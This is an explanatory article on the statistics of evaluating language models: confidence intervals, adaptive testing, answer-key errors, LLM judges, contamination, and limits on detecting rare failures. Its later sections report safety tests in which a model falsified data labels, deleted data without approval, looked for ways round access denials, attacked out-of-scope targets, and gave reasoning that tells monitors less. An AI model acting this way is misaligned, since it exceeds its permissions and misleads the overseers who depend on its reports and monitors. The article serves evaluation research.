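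The tool can also stop without reaching its target, because a fallback ends testing when the interval has nearly stopped shrinking. With 198 questions and evenly spread success probabilities, even unlimited answers would leave a 97% interval for generalized accuracy about 9 points wide, so the run could end only through the fallback. An evaluator should report which rule ended the run.

If a model seems to succeed less than 1% of the time, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so testing continues for longer.

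### Which questions reveal most

*Item response theory*, which came out of educational testing, describes each question by how its chance of a right answer rises with ability. In the common two-parameter version, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, or how steeply the curve rises. The mixed models described earlier use the same curve with one slope for all questions. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. With a = 1, a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and one four units above has a 98% chance.

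How much one answer reveals about ability is called its *Fisher information*. It is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the answer. The slope is a·p(1 − p) and the variance is p(1 − p), so the information is

a²·p(1 − p).

A question's information is largest when p is one half, because a small change in ability then changes the chance of success most. A model that is almost sure to succeed would still almost surely succeed with slightly less ability. With a = 1, the information is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.018 when p is 0.98, so it takes 14 of the easy questions to equal one well-matched question.

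An adaptive test uses this by asking the most informative question, updating the ability estimate and then choosing the next question. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) stops testing when the uncertainty falls below a set threshold, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies adaptive question selection to safety tests.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models, then followed six other models through their training. On MMLU, adaptive selection used one-fiftieth as many questions as random selection, yet its scores were steadier and better predicted how the models ranked on a related test. The adaptive test rarely picks questions with very low discrimination, many of which had wrong answer keys.

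### Why a nearly perfect score measures ability poorly

A test is *saturated* when the best models get almost everything right. Their scores then look precise because p(1 − p) is small. On 100 equally hard questions, the standard error is 5 points for a model that scores 50% and 1.4 points for one that scores 98%. On the ability scale, with a = 1, the order reverses, and the standard error is 0.2 units for the first model and 0.7 for the second.

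GPT-6 Astra, for example, got 49 of 50 questions right on TheoPhysEval. The Wilson interval, about 90% to 99.6%, spans only ten points of accuracy, but the odds of a right answer range from about 9 to 1 to about 280 to 1. If the questions were equally hard, that would be a range of 3.5 units of ability, three times the range for a model that got 25 right. A perfect score would put no upper limit on the estimate of ability.

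Two models that score 98% and 99% may differ greatly or hardly at all on harder problems. Adaptive selection can help by concentrating on the hardest questions in the bank, and Hofmann and colleagues found that their ability scores kept rising with training more consistently than the baselines' scores did. Once a model can easily answer every question in the bank, adaptive selection can't help, and the test makers have to write harder questions.

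### When the new model has different strengths

A short test of this kind gets most of its evidence from other models. Their results determine the difficulty of every question, the new model's few answers place it on the ability scale, and the curve then predicts its results on the remaining questions. Like the simple mixed model, this assumes that the same questions are hard for every model. Hofmann and colleagues give each model a single ability number per test, partly because equations with several abilities worked less well on their data.

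Suppose half the questions in a bank are algebra and half are geometry, and earlier models did equally well on both. The algebra questions have higher discrimination, so the adaptive test asks only those. A new model trained heavily in algebra gets 90% of them right but would get only 50% of the geometry questions right. The test estimates its accuracy at about 90%, although its accuracy on the whole bank would be 70%. Asking more algebra questions would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

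The correction used by Wu and colleagues would fix this. Every question has a known, nonzero chance of being selected, so the test includes some geometry questions, and the model scores 40 points lower on them than predicted. Geometry questions make up half the bank, so the corrections average −20 points and the estimate approaches 70% as the test goes on. Because the predictions are bad, the evaluator would have to accept a wider interval or run a longer test.

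| Method | If the predictions or the equation are wrong | If the evaluator stops at will |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Wider interval, still valid in large samples | No guarantee |
| Hsu and Shekhar, in theory | Wider interval, still valid | Valid |
| *CELEUS* | Wider interval, still valid | Valid |
| Pilditch | Interval may miss too often | No guarantee of coverage |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Estimate may be biased | No guarantee |

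Elaborate selection may add little even when the old models are a good guide. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) uses just five earlier models to pick a good random subset of questions. Methods that learn which questions to keep improve with more records, yet this simple approach remained comparable to the best of them with hundreds or thousands of models. It has the same weakness as other short tests, though. A subset chosen because it suited five earlier models is no longer a plain random sample, so the ordinary confidence interval doesn't apply, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the subset will suit a new model.

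## Which errors does a confidence interval leave out?

The intervals so far account for sampling error, which depends on the questions and answers the evaluator happened to collect. They leave out *systematic error*, which shifts the score in one direction and doesn't shrink as the sample grows. For example, if a model can solve 80% of the questions in a population, but a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong and the model never matches a wrong one, its expected score is 72%.

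| Questions | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% to 81% | about 55% |
| 400 | 68% to 76% | about 4% |
| 10,000 | 71% to 73% | practically zero |

The typical total error is √(standard error² + systematic error²). Going from 100 questions to 10,000 cuts the standard error from 4.5 points to 0.4, but the total error falls only from 9.2 points to 8.0. Someone has to check the answer key to find the remaining 8 points of systematic error, because adding more questions would never reveal them.

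### FrontierMath's answer key

Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in FrontierMath before Epoch AI used it. Epoch AI then estimated from a second review of a random subsample that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error. In May 2026 it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It followed this with a human review and released a second version on 12 June. The changelog lists 135 of the 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, which matches Epoch AI's figure of 42% with errors.

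A confidence interval around the original estimate of 1 in 20 would have accounted for chance variation in which problems went to second review, but it couldn't have accounted for errors that the second reviewers also missed.

For example, the statement of one public problem contained a mistake, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as misstated. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems. If correct reasoning always led to an answer marked wrong on those problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 51.7% for that model on the old Tiers 1–3, which may have been close to the maximum even though it looks like success on only half of the mathematics.

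Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models score higher on the new version, while the rankings are similar. On Tier 4, GPT-5.5 went from 35.4% in OpenAI's announcement to about 75% in The Decoder's report on the corrected version. The corrections could explain most of that increase, but not all of it. The old score was 17 of 48 private problems, and the new version has 41. If GPT-5.5 kept all 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%. At least a couple of additional correct answers must therefore come from different settings or from chance.

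If wrong answer keys are spread at random, they lower every model's score by about the same proportion, which can leave the ranking intact but narrows the gaps between models. Two models that solve 90% and 80% of sound problems would score 52% and 46% if 43% of the keys were wrong. The lead would shrink from 10 points to 6, and a paired comparison would need about 1.7 times as many questions to detect it. Errors may also not be random. *HLE-Verified*, a revision of the expert-written test Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), warns that faulty questions concentrated in one subject could favour some families of models over others.

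### Checking only the answers marked wrong

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 points on the revised test and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that had contained errors, which implies that roughly a quarter of the questions were faulty. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a much larger change on HLE's physics questions, where average accuracy over four attempts with tools rose from 47% to 79% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 47% to 76% for Claude Fable 5. On three other physics tests, the auditors examined 152 cases and blamed the question or the grader for 148 of them and the model for four.

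These results show that the old scores were too low, but the new ones could be too high. On the three other tests, the auditors excluded flawed questions, so the corrected scores of 85% to 95% cover only the remaining questions, which may be easier. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) had a language model recheck answers to questions about images, but only those that the official grader had marked wrong. On one test, ST-VQA, the model accepted 28% to 48% of these answers, which raised scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. Such a check can never lower a score, because it leaves out wrong answers that were marked right. An evaluator should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

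Humans can't reread every question, so researchers have tried to automate the search for faulty ones. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed flagged tasks from five tests and recalculated the published scores. The average score rose on all five, by about 13 points on DABstep, a data analysis test. Removing only the tasks with major faults had a smaller effect, so the corrected score depends on how strict the audit is. The paper sensibly recommends publishing the corrected score next to the raw one.

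*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses patterns in models' answers to look for wrong labels. Of the items that the method flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Reviewers could use the method to decide where to start, but it isn't accurate enough to certify a test. If it flagged 50 of 1,000 questions and these rates held, about 40 of the flagged questions and about 29 of the other 950 would be faulty.

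### A grader that is right nine times out of ten

Even with a perfect key, something has to decide whether an answer matches it. The grader may be a program that compares text or formulas, or another language model, usually called an LLM judge. Suppose a grader correctly marks 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. It then gives credit to 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so a model with accuracy a has an expected score of

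0.95a + 0.10(1 − a) = 0.10 + 0.85a.

If the observed score is 30%, a is 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%. The error isn't a constant that the evaluator could subtract from every score:

| True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 23.5% | 30% |
| 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 86.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

This grader raises weak models' scores, lowers strong models' scores and shrinks every gap by 15%. If its error rates were the same for every model, the expected scores would still rank the models correctly. But LLM judges tend to favour long answers, confident answers and answers from the same model as the judge. Suppose two models are both right half the time, and the judge accepts 10% of the first model's wrong answers but 16% of the second's, because the second's answers are longer. Their expected scores are 52.5% and 55.5%. On 5,000 questions, that 3-point gap would usually be significant in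 an ordinary test, although the judge is right about 90% of the time for both models.

### Correcting the score with human grades

An evaluator who knew the two error rates could solve the equation above for a. The rates depend on the questions and the model, however, so figures from some other test may not apply. A safer method is to have people grade a random sample of the same model's answers. In its simplest form, *prediction-powered inference* uses the estimate

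average AI grade on many answers + average of (human grade − AI grade) on a few.

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. Suppose the judge above grades 2,000 answers to different questions, and both the judge and a person grade another 200. If the samples come out as expected, the judge's average is 30% and the correction is −6.5 points. The variance of the estimate is

(variance of AI grades)/2,000 + (variance of the human–AI difference)/200.

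| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI grades alone | 30.0% | 28.0% to 32.0% |
| Human grades alone | 23.5% | 17.6% to 29.4% |
| Corrected AI grades | 23.5% | 19.0% to 28.0% |
| Corrected, with the best weight | 23.5% | 19.6% to 27.4% |

The correction more than doubles the width of the interval, because 200 comparisons give only a rough estimate of the bias. The AI grades still help, because without them people would have to grade about 340 answers to get the same precision. In the last row, the evaluator multiplies the AI grades by 0.66 in both terms. The weighted terms still cancel on average, so the estimate stays unbiased, and the AI grades add less noise at the lower weight.

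Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, extends this correction to nine common hypothesis tests and packages them in a free program called evalstats. In Arawjo's simulations, an uncorrected judge could produce false positives even when it agreed well with people, which researchers often cite in its defense. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". For right-or-wrong grades, high agreement measured by Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) didn't eliminate the risk.

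This is probably because such measures depend mainly on whether two graders rank answers alike, and a small bonus for one model's style hardly changes the rankings. When the judge has little random noise, that bonus stands out and appears in the test result as a difference in quality. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, researchers combine several judges, set aside a validation set and have two people rate a random subset. The judge reaches "substantial agreement" but still produces a highly significant false finding.

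Arawjo advises using a judge only if the squared correlation between its grades and people's is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The squared correlation in the example above is 0.62. The best weight is hard to estimate from a few human grades, so evalstats pulls its estimate towards a more stable value and allows for the remaining uncertainty. It reports no results with fewer than 15 human grades, a cutoff that Arawjo calls only loosely informed by the simulations. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, which agrees with Bowyer and colleagues' results.

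All of this treats the human grades as correct. On difficult questions they may not be, as the errors in TheoPhysEval's human solutions showed.

### Has the model seen the questions?

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data. If a model recalls 10% of the answers and can solve 60% of the other questions, it scores 64%. Repeating the test doesn't remove this error, because the model recalls the same answers every time.

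Some black-box tests look for signs of recall in a model's reasoning. For *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026) took 100 passages from books known to be in OpenAI's and Anthropic's training data, and 100 from books published after May 2025. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini for the next word of each passage and collected the reasoning that the providers returned. The reasoning tended to be confident for familiar passages and more hesitant for new ones.

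The best simple signal for telling familiar passages from new ones was another language model's rating of how uncertain the reasoning sounded. Ratings for the two groups differed by 0.73 standard deviations for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.49 for GPT-5 mini. If the ratings follow bell curves, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of new passages would catch only about 18% of familiar ones for Claude and 12% for GPT-5 mini. Counting words such as "wait" gave a weaker signal, and the consistency of repeated reasoning gave none for Claude.

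The full method, BlackSpectrum, converts each piece of reasoning to a list of numbers and measures whether it is closer to reasoning about famous quotations or about invented text. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, it detected up to 1.9 times as many familiar passages as earlier methods. False alarms can still outnumber correct detections when few questions have leaked. If 50 of 500 test questions were in the training data, a test with an 18% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag nine leaked questions and about 22 clean ones. Part of the separation could come from differences between older and newer books. The method also requires reasoning text, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces now return only as a summary or not at all.

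An evaluator can instead compare scores on exposed and unexposed questions. This is possible for FrontierMath because OpenAI doesn't have all the solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the old version's 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. It had both the problems and the solutions for 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups and did the same for GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4.

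| Model and tier | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences significant. For Tiers 1–3, this is weak evidence against a real gap, because the interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −5 to 25 points. With 53 held-back problems, the comparison has 80% power only for gaps of about 21 points or more.

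On Tier 4, the models scored higher on the held-back problems, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. An exact test gives p-values of about 0.07 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 0.03 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Keeping problems secret can't raise scores, so the held-back problems were probably easier or had fewer faulty answer keys. In that case, the difference in difficulty could mask real contamination. The test maker can prevent this by choosing the held-back problems at random. It also helps to test models from developers who had no access to any of the problems, because access can't explain a gap between their scores on the two sets.

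Errors in a test's answer key can also suggest that a model trained on the test, since a model has little reason to give a particular wrong answer unless it has learned it. Land looks for models that match the key on mislabeled items unusually often. But such a model could have learned the same mistake from an older dataset, because test makers often copy labels from earlier tests.

### Keeping the questions secret

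A *sequestered* test keeps its questions away from developers and the public, so developers can't train on them by accident. The test maker runs the models and publishes only the scores, as Epoch AI does with most of FrontierMath. But if a model runs on its developer's servers, the test maker has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them.

Keeping test problems secret also doesn't ensure that they are new. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Outsiders can't report mistakes in questions they can't read, so a secret test needs a stronger internal audit than a public one.

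Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a test that avoids both memorised solutions and wrong answer keys. It has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026, and a model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The remaining risk is that the Lean version of a problem differs from what mathematicians meant. The design also works only for questions whose answers a computer can verify, which excludes most of what people ask these models.

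### The same model under other settings

A score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI requires answers in a fixed format and gives no credit otherwise. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The repeated runs made that average more precise, but it still doesn't measure the model's scientific knowledge.

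Missing answers can change a score by more than the full width of its confidence interval. When Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2025, it reported a score of 2%, plus or minus 2 points, for solving one problem out of 48. Network errors or timeouts had interrupted eight of the others, and Epoch AI's rules sent these straight to grading, where they were generally marked wrong. If Grok 4 had finished and solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% but could have scored as high as 25%, because three samples failed after at least ten retries. Dropping failed samples from the total can bias the score, since a model may time out more often on hard problems. The evaluator can instead publish two scores, one counting every failure as wrong and the other counting every failure as right.

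Token limits particularly affect long reasoning. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's limit tenfold because models were increasingly hitting it, and reran several of the best models. Under the current rules, a model must answer once it has used 660,000 tokens and is cut off at a million. Models can also write and run Python code on FrontierMath, so scores with and without tools measure different abilities.

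Such choices probably explain the gap between Epoch AI's 55% and Anthropic's 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI couldn't identify the exact cause because developers often don't publish the prompt and temperature they used. A discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a wider gap from early 2025. OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini included one FrontierMath score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%, while Epoch AI's run gave 11%. More computation, tools or majority voting could have produced the higher score.

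In May 2026 Google's AI co-mathematician, an agent system, scored 48% on the old Tier 4, against 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a guide to the test by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that Google's system ran without the limits on computation that applied to other models, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the lead came from the system and how much from the extra computation.

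### Varying the settings on purpose

An evaluator can measure this sensitivity by running the same questions under several settings. Suppose four reasonable wordings of the prompt give scores of 61%, 64%, 66% and 69%. Their mean is 65% and their standard deviation is 3.4 points. If the four resemble a random sample of the wordings users might choose, the 95% interval for the average over all such wordings is 60% to 70%, using a multiplier of 3.18 instead of 1.96 because there are only four scores. A customer who will use one other wording needs a range for a single new score, which is 53% to 77%. Four wordings are too few to give a narrower range, even with thousands of questions.

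Token limits and tools need different treatment because they aren't drawn at random. A customer knows whether their system will have a Python tool, so an average of the scores with and without one would not describe any customer's situation. The evaluator should report scores for each setting separately. Testing combinations of settings is also better than changing one at a time, because a higher token limit may have no effect at low reasoning effort and a large effect at high effort. An evaluator who tried it only at low effort would wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

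Two prompts, two token limits and tools on or off make eight combinations. If testing them all is too expensive, the evaluator can assign questions to combinations at random and estimate each setting's average effect from all the answers. To compare models, the evaluator must either use the same settings for all of them, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did in their retests, or use the settings each developer recommends. These two approaches can produce different rankings, so the evaluator has to state which one they used when publishing the result.

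### When the service changes

A model's name doesn't fully identify the system that produced the answers. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, to keep the questions secure, after checking on public tests that the model did as well there as on DeepSeek's own service. But Fireworks' service failed so often that Epoch AI had to use a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3, retrying each until it finished. The smaller sample widened the interval, which is better than counting the failures as wrong answers.

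A model may also reach users through a website that adds its own tools. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two tests of GPT-5 Pro, one through the ChatGPT website with web search and one through the programming interface. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same. The equal totals don't show that the two services behave alike, and the different problems could be due to chance, because a model with some chance of solving each problem could also solve a different set if it were tested twice through the same service.

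To detect a change over time, the evaluator can repeat a fixed set of questions on later dates, so that only answer variance obscures the change. Suppose the set has 200 questions with ten answers to each, and the mean answer variance is 0.125, as for a model that scores 50% and follows the pattern Wang found. The standard error of the change between two dates is then 1.1 points, and the check has 80% power to detect a change of about 3 points. Detecting a 1-point drop, such as a lower-precision copy might cause, would take nearly 20,000 answers on each date. A fixed set will detect a replaced model or a broken setting but miss most small changes, so the evaluator should publish the test date, the provider and the exact version name with the score.

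## What do passed tests show about rare failures and untested conditions?

A model that passes every test can still fail in use. The failure may be too rare to have turned up in the tests, or it may happen only in conditions that the tests didn't include. Running more tests of the same kind makes rare failures more likely to turn up, but it may not reveal failures that happen only in untested conditions.

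### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs and an evaluator draws m inputs independently. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)ᵐ. The evaluator can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely, so the upper limit is the rate at which

(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and that of 0.05 is very close to −3. The limit is therefore about 3/m, an approximation that medical researchers call the rule of three.

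| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

This limit puts the whole 5% error on one side, whereas the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval puts 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/m. Some developers need a stronger claim, such as 95% confidence that a million uses have less than a 5% chance of producing any failure. That would take about 58 million tests without a failure.

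The limit is the highest failure rate that the tests can't rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be zero. Drug regulators sometimes use 3/n to assign a frequency to a side effect that doctors reported only after the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an effect nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. It also notes that the rule works for subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 tests were in Spanish, the limit for Spanish is 5.8%.

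*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, suggests checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever a trial reports none. The same check applies to graders. If a grader detects only half of a model's failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 clean tests doubles to 0.6%. This limit also assumes that the tests are independent. A thousand answers to 100 prompts may provide little more information than 100 tests, which would put the limit close to 3%.

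OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a failure that a small test would probably have missed. Apollo Research gave the model a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, 0.17%, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified labels. A test of 100 runs was enough to find the failure in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of them.

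### Forecasting from tests the model passed

A prompt that produces a safe answer once might produce a harmful one if it is tried a thousand more times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to learn more from tests that found no failures. They measure each prompt's chance of producing a given harmful behaviour, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to estimate how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger number of uses.

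They found that the logarithm of the highest chance tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a chance of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If the pattern continues, the next exponents are 2.7 and 1.8, so the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have a chance of about 0.2% and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

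Of the forecasts for harmful instructions that used only 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for a developer deciding whether to delay a release, though far less precise than an ordinary confidence interval. The method fits its line to just the ten riskiest prompts, so the forecasts depend heavily on which prompts the test included. In the experiments on the single riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

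Outsiders would find the method hard to use because Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the chances from token probabilities, which many providers withhold. Measuring a one-in-a-million chance by sampling answers instead takes millions of them per prompt. The forecasts also assume, like the 3/m limit, that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use.

### When the mix of uses differs from the test

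If users send a different mix of inputs from the one in the test, the failure rate can change even though the model hasn't. An evaluator who knows both mixes can correct for this. Suppose a test has 900 English questions and 100 Spanish ones, and the model fails on 9 of the English questions (1%) and 10 of the Spanish ones (10%). Its failure rate on the test is 1.9%. If half of all real questions are in Spanish, the expected failure rate in use is

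0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%.

This is called *reweighting* because it multiplies each result by its group's share of use divided by its share of the test. Each Spanish result counts five times and each English one 0.56 times. The standard error rises from 0.4 points to 1.5 because half of the estimate now depends on only 100 questions. If the model had passed all 1,000 questions, reweighting would also raise the upper limit on its failure rate, from 0.3% for the test's mix of languages to 1.5% for the mix in use.

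Suppose that a tenth of users upload photographs of handwritten questions, which the test didn't include. Their weight would be 10% divided by zero. The model might fail on all of the photographs or none of them, so its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, even if the estimates for typed questions were exact. Testing more typed questions can't narrow that range. The evaluator has to test photographs or assume that they resemble something already tested.

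Even within a group, the questions in the test may differ from those in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a general limit on the resulting error. The failure rate in use can differ from the failure rate in the test by at most τ, the largest difference in total frequency that any set of inputs has between the test and real use. A τ of 2 percentage points hardly matters when measuring an accuracy of about 70%, but it is more than six times the 0.3% maximum failure rate that a thousand tests without a failure seemed to guarantee.

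### Srivastava's bound

The worst mismatch occurs when a harmful condition is very rare in testing but common in use. In Srivastava's example, developers tested a self-driving car on hardly any snowy roads, but its owner drives only in a snowy region.

If each random test has probability ε of including a condition, the chance that m tests all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When ε is 0.0001 and m is 1,000, this chance is 0.90. For a 95% chance of including the condition at least once, the evaluator needs about ln(20)/ε tests, or roughly 30,000 for this ε.

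Suppose δ is 0.1 and the model always fails under the condition. It will then fail about 100,000 times in a million uses. The evaluator may well have seen the model pass a thousand tests and therefore expected at most 3,000 failures. The 3/m limit was correct for the mix of cases in the test, where the model fails only 0.01% of the time.

A better statistical method can't correct for tests that miss a condition, as a comparison of two models shows. One model never fails. The other behaves identically except under a condition that arises in 10% of uses, where it always fails. Their failure rates in use are therefore 0% and 10%. In 90% of evaluations, the tests miss the condition and the two models produce the same evidence, so the evaluator has to give both the same estimate. An estimate of 0%, for example, is right for the first model but 10 points too low for the second. Because the true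 rates are 10 points apart, the error of any shared estimate averages at least 5 points over the two models. This happens in 90% of evaluations, so the average error over all evaluations is at least 4.5 points.

Srivastava's general formula for the minimum error is

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ,

where L is how much more harm the model does under the condition than otherwise, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here L is 1 and the formula gives 2.3 points. That is half the figure above because the proof uses a looser inequality.

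The bound describes a worst case. It assumes that the unsafe model shows no sign of its problem outside the condition, that its failures are unmistakable, and that the evaluator samples at random without knowing anything about real use. If the model failed only half the time under the condition, the evaluator would need about 60,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Testing is easier if the problem also shows outside the condition. For example, a car that drives badly in snow probably also drives somewhat worse in heavy rain, which the tests may have included. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds don't imply that ordinary trained models have hidden conditions of this kind.

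Srivastava also proves a limit for evaluators who choose each question based on earlier answers. The proof uses a condition scattered at random over all possible inputs, which no strategy can find faster than guessing. But such a condition is normally as rare in use as in testing, so with the numbers above, the minimum error is only about 0.002 points. To show that a condition could be common in use and still be missed by every practical search, Srivastava has to assume a specially constructed model and rely on unproven assumptions from cryptography. The bound for random testing therefore matters most for ordinary evaluations, and evaluators can take steps to address it.

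### Drawing the tests from real use

If the tests are a random sample of real use, ε equals δ. A condition that affects a tenth of uses would then appear in about 100 of 1,000 tests, and 30 tests would have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

Before releasing a new model, developers can test it on past conversations between users and its predecessor. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers remove the old model's last answer from each conversation and have the new model write its own. A grader then counts how often the new answers show each kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations this way and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

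The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates after release, on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. For categories with smaller changes, assuming that the old model's rate would continue was more accurate than the simulation in six of nine cases. Differences between the simulated environment and the real one caused more error than changes in what users asked.

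OpenAI also simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring model flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. It flagged no results from either model in the most severe category, in which the misbehaviour is part of a broader plan. The rule of three gives an upper limit for that category of about 55 cases per million tasks. This limit holds only for tasks like those in the sample, and only if the monitor would have flagged every case. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', so it treats the simulation mainly as evidence about internal use.

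Past conversations can't include uses that people will invent only once they have the new model. They are also private, so outside evaluators generally can't get them, as OpenAI acknowledges. An outsider can ask a customer for a sample of recent requests, as the hospital choosing a model for its doctors could, or use public collections of conversations, though the mix of conversations in these may be quite different.

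### Testing the conditions that cause concern

An evaluator who suspects that a particular condition causes failures can test it directly. If 300 tests under that condition produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. If the condition affects a tenth of uses, a failure rate below 1% would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Direct testing is especially useful for rare conditions, since random testing would need about 30,000 tests to have a good chance of including a condition that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

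An evaluator who deliberately oversamples some conditions can measure the overall failure rate only by reweighting the results, which requires knowing how common each condition is in use. Collections of difficult prompts usually lack this information. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and says that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. In six of the nine categories in the study of simulated deployment, such prompts predicted real rates less accurately than the simulation did.

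The results may also fail to carry over to similar conditions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model reviewed GPT-6 Astra's planned action and refused permission. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In another test, Astra met a warning from the work environment, such as a denial of access, and in 19% of runs it looked for another way to finish the task. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the model respects restrictions.

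The wording of a test's instructions can greatly change the failure rate. UK AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. With only the second wording, the measured failure rate would have been 0.4% instead of 12%.

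### Monitoring after release

Once people are using the model, the evaluator can observe what they ask instead of guessing. If a condition always makes the model fail and affects one use in ten, monitoring about 30 uses gives a 95% chance of detecting at least one failure. If the monitor catches only half the failures, it takes about 60 uses. But these failures happen to real users, so monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when a single failure could be catastrophic. It works well for limiting frequent, minor harms.

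OpenAI monitors all external traffic in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools. The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, but OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. As with a clean test, what a month without alerts shows therefore depends on how many failures the monitor would have noticed.

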